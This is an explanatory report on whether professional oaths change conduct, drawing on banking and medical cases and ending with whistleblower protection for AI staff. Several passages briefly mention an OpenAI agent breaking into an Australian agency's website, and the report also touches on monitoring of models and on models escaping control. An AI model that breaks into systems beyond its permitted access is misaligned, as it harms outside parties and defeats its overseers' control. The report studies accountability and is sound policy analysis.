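When the researchers asked students whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would write the cheating software. Of the other 44 students, 12 would. The researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, and students who follow such news may simply be more scrupulous. Still, this side finding is a reason to teach oath-takers about real failures as well as giving them a text to recite.

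### The Dutch banker's oath

Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in a bank to take an oath modelled on the Hippocratic one, and those who break it face disciplinary proceedings. Bankers promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre when weighing them against others. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested whether a reminder of this promise changes the advice that customers receive.

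Between August 2019 and March 2020, researchers sent 51 trained people, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two large banks. Each asked about a loan for an €8,000 car and had €12,000 in savings. Paying from savings would leave €4,000, more than the €3,800 reserve a Dutch budgeting institute recommended for someone in that position, so the loan would mainly have benefited the bank. In a third of the visits, the customer first asked what the banker's oath was for. In another third, the customer complained that their own bank cared more about profits than clients, and asked how this one protected clients' interests. The remaining customers began by talking about the car.

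Without a reminder, 31 of 67 advisers (46.3%) recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. After the question about the oath, 20 of 67 did (29.9%). After the question about clients' interests, 24 of 67 did (35.8%), which the researchers could not distinguish statistically from the result without a reminder. They suggest that the oath stands for more than clients' interests. But only four fewer advisers favoured the loan after the oath question than after the question about clients' interests, far too few to support that conclusion. The average strength of the advice also barely changed. The reminder mainly increased the share of advisers who were neutral, which was 17.9% after a mention of the oath and 4.5% without one.

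All the advisers should already have sworn the oath, so the experiment shows the effect of a reminder and can't show how people who had never sworn would have behaved. It does show that swearing was not enough, because nearly half of the advisers who weren't reminded of their promise to put the customer first steered a customer towards an unnecessary loan.

Regulators expected the oath to have a larger effect. Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch policy experts to predict the results, and their answers implied that mentioning the oath would reduce loan-first advice by 26 points. The actual reduction was 16 points. An earlier experiment used a similar test to evaluate an ethics training programme at a Dutch bank and found no effect.

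### The signature at the top of the form

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest when they sign a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The idea was attractive and cheap to implement. Governments adopted it, and other researchers cited the paper hundreds of times.

The finding that signing a form at the beginning rather than the end reduces dishonesty did not replicate. The five researchers who had reported it joined two colleagues to test it again. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) describes their six new experiments with 5,794 people, none of which found an effect. One repeated an original experiment on 101 students, this time with 1,235 participants.

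The 2012 paper also included a field study of 13,488 car insurance policies. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines research methods, showed that somebody had fabricated the data. As many customers appeared to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none more than 50,000. Many customers had rounded their earlier odometer readings, but nobody had rounded the readings they reported during the experiment. Half the records were near-copies of the other half, in a different font. The file could not show who was responsible. The journal retracted the paper that September, according to Mazar's note on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers comment on their joint papers. The Harvard Crimson's *HBS Professors' Research Submitted for Retraction Following Allegations of Fraudulent Data* reports that Ariely said he still believed in the principle behind the paper.

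The failure mainly concerns where people sign. Two of the experiments, one from each paper, also found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing. Kristal and colleagues consider this too little evidence to judge whether signing helps, and they make no claim about oaths in general. Another note on Many Co-Authors lists five papers in which people who made an honesty pledge beforehand cheated less, and one in which they cheated more.

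The episode is still a reason for caution about the rest of the literature, because effects have tended to shrink as studies improved. The two laboratory experiments of 2012 reported reductions in cheating of 1.05 and 0.53 standard deviations. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 124 results on oaths and similar pledges that found an average of 0.27, or as little as 0.14 after correcting for unpublished failed experiments. Their own estimate was 0.09. These studies did not all test the same thing, but anyone who expects an oath to transform conduct is probably relying on the older and smaller ones. Mazar and Ariely were also among Zickfeld's many collaborators, but Zickfeld handled the data and the analysis, and the team registered its plans in advance and published its data, precautions that the 2012 paper lacked.

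### The missing comparison for doctors

None of these experiments tested doctors, so they don't show whether the Declaration of Geneva changes how doctors behave. Testing this directly would be difficult because if every graduate of a medical school recites the pledge, there is nobody to compare them with. A comparison between schools would mix up the effect of the pledge with differences in teaching and admissions. If the pledge is optional, the most conscientious students may be the most likely to take it, so better conduct among them would not prove that the oath works. A study of people who volunteered for an AI developers' oath would have the same flaw. The Dutch method avoids both problems. Researchers could remind a randomly chosen half of a group of doctors about the pledge they once took and compare what the two halves do, though this too would test only the effect of the reminder.

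It is much easier to ask doctors whether their oath influences them, but their answers would measure attitudes, which can differ greatly from conduct. DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reported that two thirds of the financial staff who swore the Dutch bankers' oath did not feel bound by it. Yet a few years later, a single question about the oath changed some advisers' recommendations. People may misjudge what influences them, or the question may have worked for reasons unrelated to feeling bound. Either way, a survey in which doctors called their pledge important would be weak evidence of how they treat patients.

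### Attention, commitment, identity and fear

An oath might work by drawing attention to a rule at the moment it applies. It might create a commitment that people dislike breaking, or appeal to their idea of the person they want to be. Or it might make them fear punishment.

Attention explains more of the results than any other mechanism. The most effective honesty oath named the specific thing participants were about to do, and oaths worked slightly better when people took them right before the temptation. The bankers had made the same commitment whether or not a customer mentioned it, so the change in their advice must have come from the customer's mention of it.

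It is harder to tell whether commitment adds anything. Zickfeld and colleagues had no group that read the same sentences without promising anything, so a reminder alone might have produced part of the benefit, though they mention earlier experiments in which oaths did better than reminders. People who retyped the best oath improved by 12.6 points over the group without an oath, while those who ticked a box improved by 5.0. The difference may reflect commitment, or it may arise because retyping a sentence makes people read it. For the 21 oaths together, the difference between typing and ticking was not statistically significant.

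In Zickfeld's anonymous experiment, appeals to honour, character and trust were among the least effective oaths. *Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2023) explains that breaking an oath can hurt a person's image in their own eyes, in the eyes of the person they deal with, and in the eyes of an audience. Because Zickfeld's participants were anonymous, they mainly risked their self-image, so the experiment can't confirm or refute the Never Again organisers' belief in public promises.

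Honesty oaths worked in a game without penalties, so fear of punishment can't be necessary for an oath to work, but it may still have helped in the banks. Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 finance professionals why a customer's question about the oath would make advisers less keen on loans. Thirty per cent thought the adviser would fear a complaint, 25% chose moral obligation, 22% chose being reminded of the oath, and 20% thought the customer would seem better informed about money. These were guesses about other people's motives, but they suggest that advisers may assume a customer who mentions the oath knows how to complain.

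### From a lie about pennies to a dangerous release

The participants in the tax game knew exactly what they had earned, so under-reporting it was plainly a lie. Hiding everything gained them about 17 pence on average, and no boss wanted them to do it. An engineer whose company is about to release a possibly dangerous model could lose her job and perhaps valuable shares, and her colleagues may be pressing her to finish. She doesn't know whether the model will hurt anybody, and she can tell herself that it will help many people. Zickfeld and colleagues think the specific oaths worked because they left less doubt about what counted as dishonest. If so, an oath should work less well when the facts are in doubt, as they usually are for a new model.

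Loyalty to others could further weaken the effect of an oath. *Committed Dishonesty*, another report of pooled results, also puts the benefit of oaths at 0.27 standard deviations, but it finds that commitment to other people or groups reduced honesty by 0.22. An engineer's attachment to her team might then cancel most of what an oath gained. However, in later experiments reported in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues (2023) found no credible evidence that commitment to another person made people less honest. They report that oaths were less effective for people with such a commitment, but the margin of error includes no difference. Brief bonds in an experiment may also be a poor guide to how loyalty affects people who have worked together for years.

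The bank visits are a better comparison because real employees had to choose between their employer's interests and an outsider's. But the outsider was sitting across the desk and brought up the oath. The people an AI model might harm are not in the room when a company approves the model's release, so somebody else would have to remind the staff of their oath. For example, whoever approves the release could sign a short factual statement at that moment, such as that every announced safety test is complete. This would make the decision more like the conditions in which oaths have worked, because the statement is specific, immediate and either true or false.

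Some people would sign the oath falsely. Even after the most effective oath in the tax game, nearly one participant in five cheated for pennies, so a company shouldn't rely on everyone keeping a promise. An oath looks more useful when one honest person is enough, as when somebody has to tell outsiders about a break-in. But that person has to act against the employer's wishes, which the tax game didn't test because it involved no employer. At Volkswagen, McNamara and colleagues note, software engineers objected to their managers about the cheating software but did not take their concerns to the authorities.

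## How medical and banking pledges are enforced

The World Medical Association (WMA) cannot punish a doctor who breaks the Declaration of Geneva, because its voting members are national associations and it neither licenses nor employs doctors. A doctor faces consequences only where a national body has written the pledge's promises into its own rules and someone enforces those rules. The Netherlands tried a more direct approach for its bankers, an oath with its own tribunal, but in September 2026 the foundation that runs the tribunal announced that it would stop doing so.

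### From the WMA's vote to national discipline

Urban Wiesing, who advised the WMA on ethics during its last revision of the pledge, holds that the 2017 vote made the new text binding on the 114 associations that were then members. He argues in *The Hippocratic Oath and the Declaration of Geneva* (2020) that an open procedure and a unanimous vote give the pledge a better claim to authority than age gives the Hippocratic Oath. But a member association may have no more power over doctors than the WMA has. For example, the Australian Medical Association announced its adoption of the pledge in *AMA formally adopts updated WMA pledge* (2018), but Australian doctors don't have to join the association, and a separate national board registers and disciplines them.

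After the 2017 revision, BioEdge reported that the pledge was part of the professional code in many countries and legally binding in some, while doctors elsewhere had adapted it or didn't use it. Germany is among the countries where it comes closest to law. The German Medical Association prints it at the front of its model professional code (Montgomery, Parsa-Parsi and Wiesing, *Das Genfer Gelöbnis des Weltärztebunds*, 2018). The model has no legal force, but Germany's seventeen regional medical chambers base their own codes on it, and state laws make those codes binding. Every doctor must belong to a chamber, which can reprimand a member for a minor breach and take a serious one to a professional court. The court can impose a fine, but only a state authority can withdraw the doctor's licence.

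A German doctor who tells a friend about a patient's illness breaks the pledge's promise of secrecy, but her medical chamber would charge her under the numbered confidentiality rule later in the professional code. A prosecutor could also charge her under the criminal code. Both cases would proceed in the same way without the pledge. A promise with no matching rule, such as gratitude to one's teachers, has hardly any disciplinary weight. The pledge explains the purpose of the rules to German doctors and might help a court interpret an unclear one.

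The body that makes the pledge binding locally can also qualify it. The Landesärztekammer Thüringen, the medical chamber for the state of Thuringia, prints the official German translation with a footnote to the clause on discrimination. There, the chamber endorses a 2019 statement from Jena by scientists who rejected the idea of human races, and recommends that doctors stop using the word "race" in the pledge. An international text can therefore vary by region without a vote by the organisation that owns it.

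In Britain, a doctor's licence does not depend on an oath. According to *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023*, the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, takes no position on oaths and has no record of who has sworn one. It judges doctors by its own guide, *Good Medical Practice*. About 70% of British medical schools use an oath, yet 85% of the public believe that their own doctors have taken one. Some patients may therefore trust their doctors because of a promise the doctors never made, although licensing protects these patients either way. The public could make the same mistake about AI developers, who are not licensed.

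### How many doctors take the pledge

While revising the Declaration of Geneva, the WMA asked all its member associations how they used it. Rheinsberg, Parsa-Parsi and colleagues (2017) report in *Medical oath* that doctors' oaths were widespread, but that countries rarely used the Declaration as the text. They call this inconsistent with the pledge's purpose, and argue that doctors everywhere should have one binding moral core, with the Declaration as the obvious candidate. The finding is easy to believe because the group included the leader of the revision and the WMA's secretary general, who would presumably have preferred to find that the Declaration was widely used.

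*Use of the Hippocratic or other professional oaths in UK medical schools* lists the texts that 19 British schools required in 2017. Seven used the Declaration, eight had their own variant, three used a statement based on the regulator's guide, and one used Louis Lasagna's modern Hippocratic Oath. In North America, the Declaration has become less common. Gamble (2019) cites a survey from 1976–77 in which 29 of 98 American schools used it. According to Crawshaw, Foster and colleagues (2016), 33.8% of American and Canadian schools used it in 1999 and 15.6% in 2009, although oaths in general had become more common and all 135 schools that answered in 2009 used one.

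The WMA has since tried to promote the pledge. Strohm (2023), writing in a German regional medical journal, reports that delegates recite it together before every Council session and General Assembly. The medical chamber for the North Rhine region also has new members recite it with the chamber's president. This seems more useful, since new members are about to come under the professional code, while the delegates are probably the doctors who least need to hear the pledge.

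These numbers are discouraging for anyone who hopes an AI developers' oath will spread on its own merits. The Declaration was backed by an international federation and had nearly seventy years to spread, yet most medical schools whose practices are known chose or wrote a different text.

### The German rules of 1931

Germany also had strict written rules on human experiments before the Nazis came to power. In 1930, doctors in Lübeck gave newborn babies a tuberculosis vaccine that a local laboratory had contaminated with dangerous bacteria, and more than seventy died. Newspapers and politicians were already criticising doctors for experimenting on hospital patients. In February 1931 the Reich interior ministry issued guidelines on new treatments and scientific experiments. Doctors had to explain an experiment and get the subject's consent. They could not experiment on children if it put the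 children at any risk, or exploit people's poverty to get their consent. When they started work, hospital doctors were supposed to sign an undertaking to follow the guidelines.

The guidelines did almost everything a careful drafter would recommend. They named particular acts, called for a personal signature, and came soon after a scandal that was still widely remembered. In some respects they were stricter than the Nuremberg Code. The Nazi government never formally withdrew them, although historians disagree about whether they had the force of law.

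They protected nobody in the concentration camps, because the state that should have enforced them was sponsoring the experiments. From 1936 the regime also controlled the discipline of doctors, through a single national chamber under Nazi leadership. Doctors could not have expected the chamber to support them if they refused to take part in the experiments, or to punish them if they agreed.

The Declaration of Geneva did not yet exist, so it cannot share the blame. On paper it was weaker than the guidelines, since it omitted consent and required no signature. Its one structural advantage was that an international body, the WMA, owned it, so no single government could rewrite it or take over the organization behind it. But the WMA's independence gave it no power inside any country, as became clear in South Africa thirty years later.

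### Steve Biko's doctors

Steve Biko, a leader of South Africa's Black Consciousness movement, died in police custody on 12 September 1977. Security police in Port Elizabeth had given him a severe head injury several days earlier. Ivor Lang, a district surgeon, examined him on 7 September and certified that he had found nothing abnormal, although Biko had visible injuries. On 11 September Lang's superior, Benjamin Tucker, let the police drive Biko to a prison in Pretoria, more than 1,000 kilometres away. He made the journey naked in the back of a Land Rover.

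At the inquest into Steve Biko's death in November 1977, the family's lawyer, Sydney Kentridge, asked one of the doctors whether the Hippocratic Oath put the patient's interests first. The doctor agreed that it did, and that he had put the interests of the security police ahead of Biko's. The magistrate nevertheless held nobody responsible for the death.

Complaints then went to the South African Medical and Dental Council, which registered the country's doctors. In 1980 it decided that the evidence did not justify a disciplinary inquiry. The WMA could only grant or withhold membership. In 1981, before anyone had disciplined the accused doctors, it readmitted South Africa's medical association, which had left five years earlier.

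A small group of other South African doctors eventually sued the medical council. In January 1985 the Supreme Court in Pretoria ordered the council to hold an inquiry. That July, a committee of the council found both Lang and Tucker guilty of misconduct. It only reprimanded Lang, and it gave Tucker a suspension that would take effect if he offended again. In October, eight years and one month after Biko's death, the full council struck Tucker off the register. It restored him in 1991, after he apologised.

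Critics could use the language of medical ethics to say what the doctors had done wrong. Kentridge used the oath to get an admission that the doctor might not have made if asked a vaguer question. The Declaration of Geneva would have served just as well, since the version then in force also put the patient's health first. The WMA had also adopted a policy on torture, the Declaration of Tokyo, two years before Biko died. But the medical council's power came from South African law, and the doctors who sued had to rely on that law and spend years and money on a case that the council should have taken up itself.

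### Doctors at Guantánamo

The United States opened its prison at Guantánamo Bay in January 2002. In 2004 *The New York Times* revealed that the International Committee of the Red Cross had accused medical staff there of helping interrogators and had called this a flagrant violation of medical ethics. Psychiatrists and psychologists on behavioural science teams advised interrogators. Medical staff also force-fed prisoners on hunger strike through nasal tubes, often while the prisoners were strapped to chairs. In 2013 an independent task force of doctors, lawyers and ethicists concluded that the defence department and the CIA had made health professionals violate their professional duties.

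No American doctor or psychologist appears to have lost a licence over the treatment of these prisoners. State boards had the power to act, because military doctors also need a state licence. New York's regulator declined to investigate an army psychologist who had advised interrogators, reasoning that he had not been practising psychology because the prisoners were not his patients. Another psychologist challenged this decision in court, but a judge dismissed the case in 2011 because the challenger had no legal standing.

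The New York decision matters for AI because it depended on the definition of practice. The people the psychologist's work could harm were outside the relationship that the licence covered. Sharma's exemption for laboratory work would leave a similar gap.

Critics of Guantánamo mostly cited the Declaration of Tokyo, which explicitly bans force-feeding. More than 250 doctors invoked the WMA's rules in a letter to *The Lancet* in 2006, and the president of the American Medical Association cited the ban in a letter to the defence secretary in 2013, but force-feeding continued. In 2014 a Navy nurse refused to take part in it, and the American Nurses Association supported him. The Navy considered discharging him but dropped the case the following year. Professional ethics may have helped protect the nurse, but it did not lead to anyone being punished for taking part.

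The Declaration of Geneva's promise about medical knowledge lost the words "even under threat" in 1983 and did not regain them until May 2005, more than three years after the prison opened. Those words are especially relevant to a military doctor under orders, but there is no sign that their absence changed anyone's conduct. The prison's medical staff went on force-feeding people after 2005. Since 2006, critics have also been able to cite the pledge's clause on human rights, which *The Revised Declaration of Geneva* reprints.

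| Case | Rule that applied | What stopped or delayed enforcement | What the pledge contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi experiments | Guidelines of 1931, with a signed undertaking | The state sponsored the experiments and controlled the profession | Nothing, since the WMA wrote it afterwards |
| Biko, 1977 | South African rules on professional misconduct | The medical council refused to hold an inquiry until a court ordered one | A standard critics could cite, alongside the Hippocratic Oath |
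| Guantánamo, from 2002 | State licensing rules | Regulators declined to investigate | Little directly, as critics relied more on the Declaration of Tokyo |

### The Dutch banker's oath and its tribunal

In medicine, the people who write the pledge are usually not the people who can punish a doctor. The Dutch combined the two functions for bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, when the state had to rescue several banks. Top executives have had to take a banker's oath since 2013. According to Euronext's *Code of Conduct for bankers*, the oath would be extended to about 90,000 employees from April 2015, along with a code of conduct. Caria, a researcher in financial law at Leiden University, called the new system a fundamental and far-reaching extension of the means of holding individual bankers to account.

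An independent foundation, the Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken, received the reports. Banks could report their own staff. According to a guide by the NVB, the Dutch banks' trade association, customers could report an employee who had broken the code and harmed their interests. They had up to five years to do so, even if the employee had left the bank, but the conduct had to have taken place after the employee took the oath.

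Herregodts and Winter, who evaluated the system in 2024, describe the foundation's general director as its gatekeeper. The director gathered information and then dropped the case, offered a settlement or brought a complaint before a disciplinary committee. The rules allowed a review of the director's decision. The foundation acted as prosecutor at the hearing. The NVB explained to bank staff that the accused could challenge a committee member's impartiality within ten days of learning who would sit. A different committee heard any appeal.

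Sanctions ranged from a reprimand or a fine to a ban of up to three years from working in the industry. The foundation also kept a register of disciplinary measures, which made bans effective in practice because a banker could not simply move to a competitor that didn't know about the case. The NVB's *Tuchtrechtreglement bancaire sector*, which contains the disciplinary rules, defines the screening that banks carry out before hiring people or moving them to new posts.

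In June 2016, members of the Tweede Kamer (2016), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the finance minister about a news report that the tribunal had not issued a ruling in its first year. Investment Officer's *Beroepsverbod voor overtreden bankierseed* reported that the tribunal that December imposed a six-month ban on an employee who had looked at several people's customer data without a business reason. Other rulings have dealt with forged documents and theft. These are ordinary workplace offences, and a bank could dismiss somebody for them without an oath.

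Outsiders could also file complaints against top executives, though this remained unusual. In March 2016 a group seeking compensation for customers who had bought interest rate swaps filed a complaint against Wiebe Draijer, then the head of Rabobank. According to Investment Officer, it accused him of breaking his oath by lying about the swaps.

### The foundation's decision to quit

On 25 September 2026 the foundation gave notice that it would end its agreement with the NVB on 1 October 2027. According to Nieuws.nl's *Stichting achter tuchtrecht voor banken stopt* (2026), the foundation accuses the banks of obstructing every improvement to the system. It says they reported almost nothing except simple cases in which they had already dismissed the employee or the authorities had already started a prosecution, and hardly ever reported managers or current employees. The tribunal's judges had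 partly stopped work in April over an NVB proposal to weaken the rules further. Talks failed, and both the disciplinary and the appeal committee refused to continue. The foundation has promised to handle cases filed before the agreement ends.

The banks disagree. In Nieuws.nl's *Banken kunnen tuchtrecht zelf ontwikkelen, vindt NVB* (2026), a spokesman for the NVB says that banks are perfectly capable of writing their own rules of conduct and that the foundation applied those rules independently. The foundation did apply them independently. Its board could not instruct the disciplinary committee, and although the NVB nominated the first board members, the board chose their successors. But the committee could rule only on the cases that reached it, and the banks knew about most of the misconduct.

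Members of parliament had raised this weakness in the Tweede Kamer during the 2021–22 session, asking whether the law should give the tribunal stronger means to make people cooperate. The finance minister replied that disciplinary rules develop best within the group they govern and that the banks had already agreed to supply information for investigations. The foundation could check that they did, and the central bank could step in if necessary. The current minister, Eelco Heinen, regrets the foundation's departure but won't set up an independent replacement. Nieuws.nl's *Heinen komt niet met eigen alternatief voor tuchtrecht banken* (2026) reports that he wants to give a new initiative by the banks a chance first.

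The advocacy group Human Rights in Finance.EU wants to abolish the tribunal. It argues in *Het bancaire tuchtrecht kan opgeheven* (2026) that the original aim was to judge the moral decisions of top bankers, and that the government lost sight of this when it extended the oath to all staff, against the advice of the Council of State. When the finance ministry later introduced an oath for insurers, it chose not to include every employee.

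The extension probably did dilute the system, but it doesn't fully explain why managers escaped discipline. They had sworn the oath as well, and a tribunal for executives alone would still have needed somebody to report them. Their offences are also harder to prove. The foundation can use a computer log to show that a clerk opened a customer's file without a reason. To discipline an executive over a risky product, it would have to prove that he failed to put customers' interests at the centre, and he could answer with market forecasts and legal advice. The specific promises that are easiest to enforce are often about the work of junior staff.

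The tribunal was of some use. Its bans stopped people whom a bank had already dismissed from quietly joining another one, and customers could complain to it about an individual. These benefits don't show whether it made bankers more honest.

### What enforcement would require in AI

The medical and banking cases suggest that an AI developers' oath would need five things for breaking it to have consequences. Some are possible without a new law.

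| Requirement | German doctors | Dutch bankers under the foundation | AI developers without a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Compulsory membership of a chamber | A record of sanctions, for use in hiring | A public list of people who have sworn |
| Complaint route | Patients can write to the chamber | Banks and harmed customers can report | Open to colleagues and to anyone a system harms |
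| Investigator | The chamber | The foundation's general director | An outside body that can ask for evidence but not demand it |
| Sanction that matters | Reprimand or fine, and the state can withdraw the licence | Reprimand, fine or a ban of up to three years | Removal from the list, with published reasons |
| Independence from employers | Doctors elect the chamber's leaders | Independent judges, but banks controlled most of the reports | Funding and members from outside the AI companies |

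A register is the easiest of these to set up. The organisers of the Never Again pledge checked nearly 3,000 signatures by hand, and the leading AI companies have few enough technical staff to do the same. But a list of signatories serves a different purpose from the Dutch register, which existed to stop banned people from finding other jobs in banking. If AI companies ignore the list when they hire, an engineer removed from it suffers little more than embarrassment. The companies could agree to consult it, or a government could require a named person who has taken the oath to approve each release. Sharma's licence would go further by making it illegal for a suspended engineer to practise.

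The complaint route should not depend on customers. Under the Dutch rule, a complainant's own interests must have suffered. The Australian agency whose website an OpenAI agent broke into would have met that condition, but nobody outside OpenAI could have complained for the first three months, until the company told the agency about the intrusion. Reports from colleagues are therefore more important in AI than in banking, where customers at least know that they have taken out a loan.

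A reporting duty on employers would help with minor offences and would probably produce a pattern similar to the Dutch one. An AI company would readily report a contractor who read users' private conversations, but it would be less likely to report an executive who shortened the safety tests, especially if the board had approved. To avoid this, the oath's drafters could have executives swear first and make promises as easy to check as the clerk's, such as a promise to sign a statement before each release. The investigator should also be able to open a case without waiting for the company to report it.

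A disciplinary body has to be independent in choosing its judges and cases and in changing its rules. It also needs some distance from government. The German case is extreme, but AI companies sell to armies and intelligence agencies, and a disciplinary body that answered to a ministry might hesitate to support an engineer who refused that ministry's order. A mixed board with its own income would be safer, though it would need funding, and the AI companies have most of the money.

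Getting evidence is the hardest part of enforcement. A medical board can usually obtain a patient's records, and the Dutch banks had at least promised to supply information. An investigator for a voluntary AI oath would need the company's test results, internal messages and access logs. Without legal powers, the investigator would depend on insiders to hand them over, often in breach of a confidentiality agreement and at the risk of their jobs.

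## Protection for AI staff who refuse or report

American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An AI developer who swears to report dangers and does so against her company's wishes therefore depends on statutes that may not cover her job, what she reported or whom she told. The oath gives her no legal protection, and neither do company commitments such as the White House accord.

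### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety team around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation non-profit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

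OpenAI accuses the three people it dismissed of violating clear policies on sensitive information, which it calls a "breach of trust". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not publicly described any of the violations. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and it does not link them to METR or Hugging Face.

The three researchers describe their dismissals differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had worked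 on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the three, Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

On 8 October they published a joint four-page letter. They denied leaking to The Information that staff were worried about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model, and they feared that the company would use their dismissals to end METR's work or restrict its access.

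Outsiders can't tell who is right. The reason Wang says she received has nothing to do with METR, so even by the researchers' own account, contact with an outside evaluator explains only part of what happened. OpenAI's account is harder to check because it contains no details. The company may have good legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but this leaves current employees unsure what they must not do. METR had already published its detailed report in late August, so the dismissals can't have been an attempt to stop it, but they could make the next person in Korbak's job more cautious.

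### The companies' case for confidentiality

OpenAI defended itself by saying that it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust". This argument has merit because safety staff know which monitoring methods fail and which security holes remain open, knowledge that would help an attacker. These staff also handle techniques that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal. A company gives outside evaluators access to such material only if it believes that everyone will respect the agreed limits, so one careless employee could make it less open with all evaluators.

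Many people who want more openness accept some of this. The signatories of a 2024 open letter on the right to warn about AI agreed that companies may protect trade secrets, and Balesni says he removed sensitive details himself. The disagreement is mostly about who decides what is sensitive.

The argument for confidentiality is much weaker when it protects only the company's reputation. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Confidentiality is also a poor defence for OpenAI's delay in telling the Australians about its agent's break-in.

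### What an oath would have changed

If Korbak, Balesni and Wang had all sworn to be candid with outside evaluators, OpenAI could have dismissed them just as easily. The oath would not have settled whether Korbak told METR something he should have kept back, or whether Wang had a legitimate reason to be in somebody's mailbox. It might have given Korbak a public text to cite in his defence, but his job already required him to talk to METR, so it is hard to see what he would have done differently.

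An oath sworn by executives could have mattered more. They might promise, for example, to give written reasons to anyone they dismiss from safety work and to let an independent person review the evidence. Korbak says he was given the reason only orally. With such a promise, there would have been either a document to examine or a clear breach, whoever was right about the underlying conduct. The reviewer could see confidential material without publishing it, which would address much of OpenAI's concern.

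The effect on the remaining staff is harder to predict. The three wrote that their abrupt removal was making colleagues afraid to speak. A worried employee could use a public list of oath-takers to see who else had promised to speak up, but her managers could see the list too.

### Whistleblower law in December 2026

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company can build very dangerous AI without breaking any law. Lawmakers in California and Washington have tried to cover such cases with rules written for AI, while the European Union has extended its general whistleblower law to reports about AI.

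| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not enacted | Applies to AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and all employees who report violations of law | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants, plus colleagues and relatives at risk of retaliation |
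| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | A manager, a colleague with power to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority | A manager, a colleague with power to act, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | The employer, national or EU authorities, and in some cases the public |
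| Remedy | Court orders, damages and legal fees, and a state fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Interim relief and compensation under national law |

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its section on staff, which FindLaw reproduces, also bars these companies from using contracts to stop staff from making protected reports. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors every quarter.

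The threshold for danger is very high. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas in New York the risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. The break-in at the Australian website qualified as an unsupervised cyberattack, but it did very little damage. An employee could argue that it revealed a far greater danger, but a court might not agree.

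LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety are probably "covered employees", though the courts may have to decide. Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late changes of this sort. "Illusion" is too strong, since the law gives many employees a right they did not have before. But companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, and they may be the first to see a danger.

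SB 53's list of recipients does not include METR, journalists or victims, which is a problem for anyone writing an oath. An employee who had promised to make sure outsiders learned of any harm done to them, and who telephoned the Australian agency in August 2026, would have had no protection under SB 53 for that call. California's older whistleblower law covers reports of lawbreaking to "a government or law enforcement agency", which may or may not include a foreign one. She would have been safer telling a manager first and then the state attorney general, who could have warned the Australians. Oath drafters could word the promise so that this route satisfies it.

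SB 53 helps employees most by making retaliation easier to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that hardly anyone in her position can prove retaliation. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge deciding whether to intervene before trial must also consider the effect on other employees who might want to speak. However, these rules apply only to protected reports, and a warning about children using a chatbot probably would not qualify as a report of catastrophic risk.

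Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is better in several respects. It would cover contractors and former staff, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. An employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. The bill would also protect staff who report that a model is poorly guarded against theft, which shows that its sponsors share the companies' worry about leaks. But it would not protect disclosures to the press or to an outside evaluator either.

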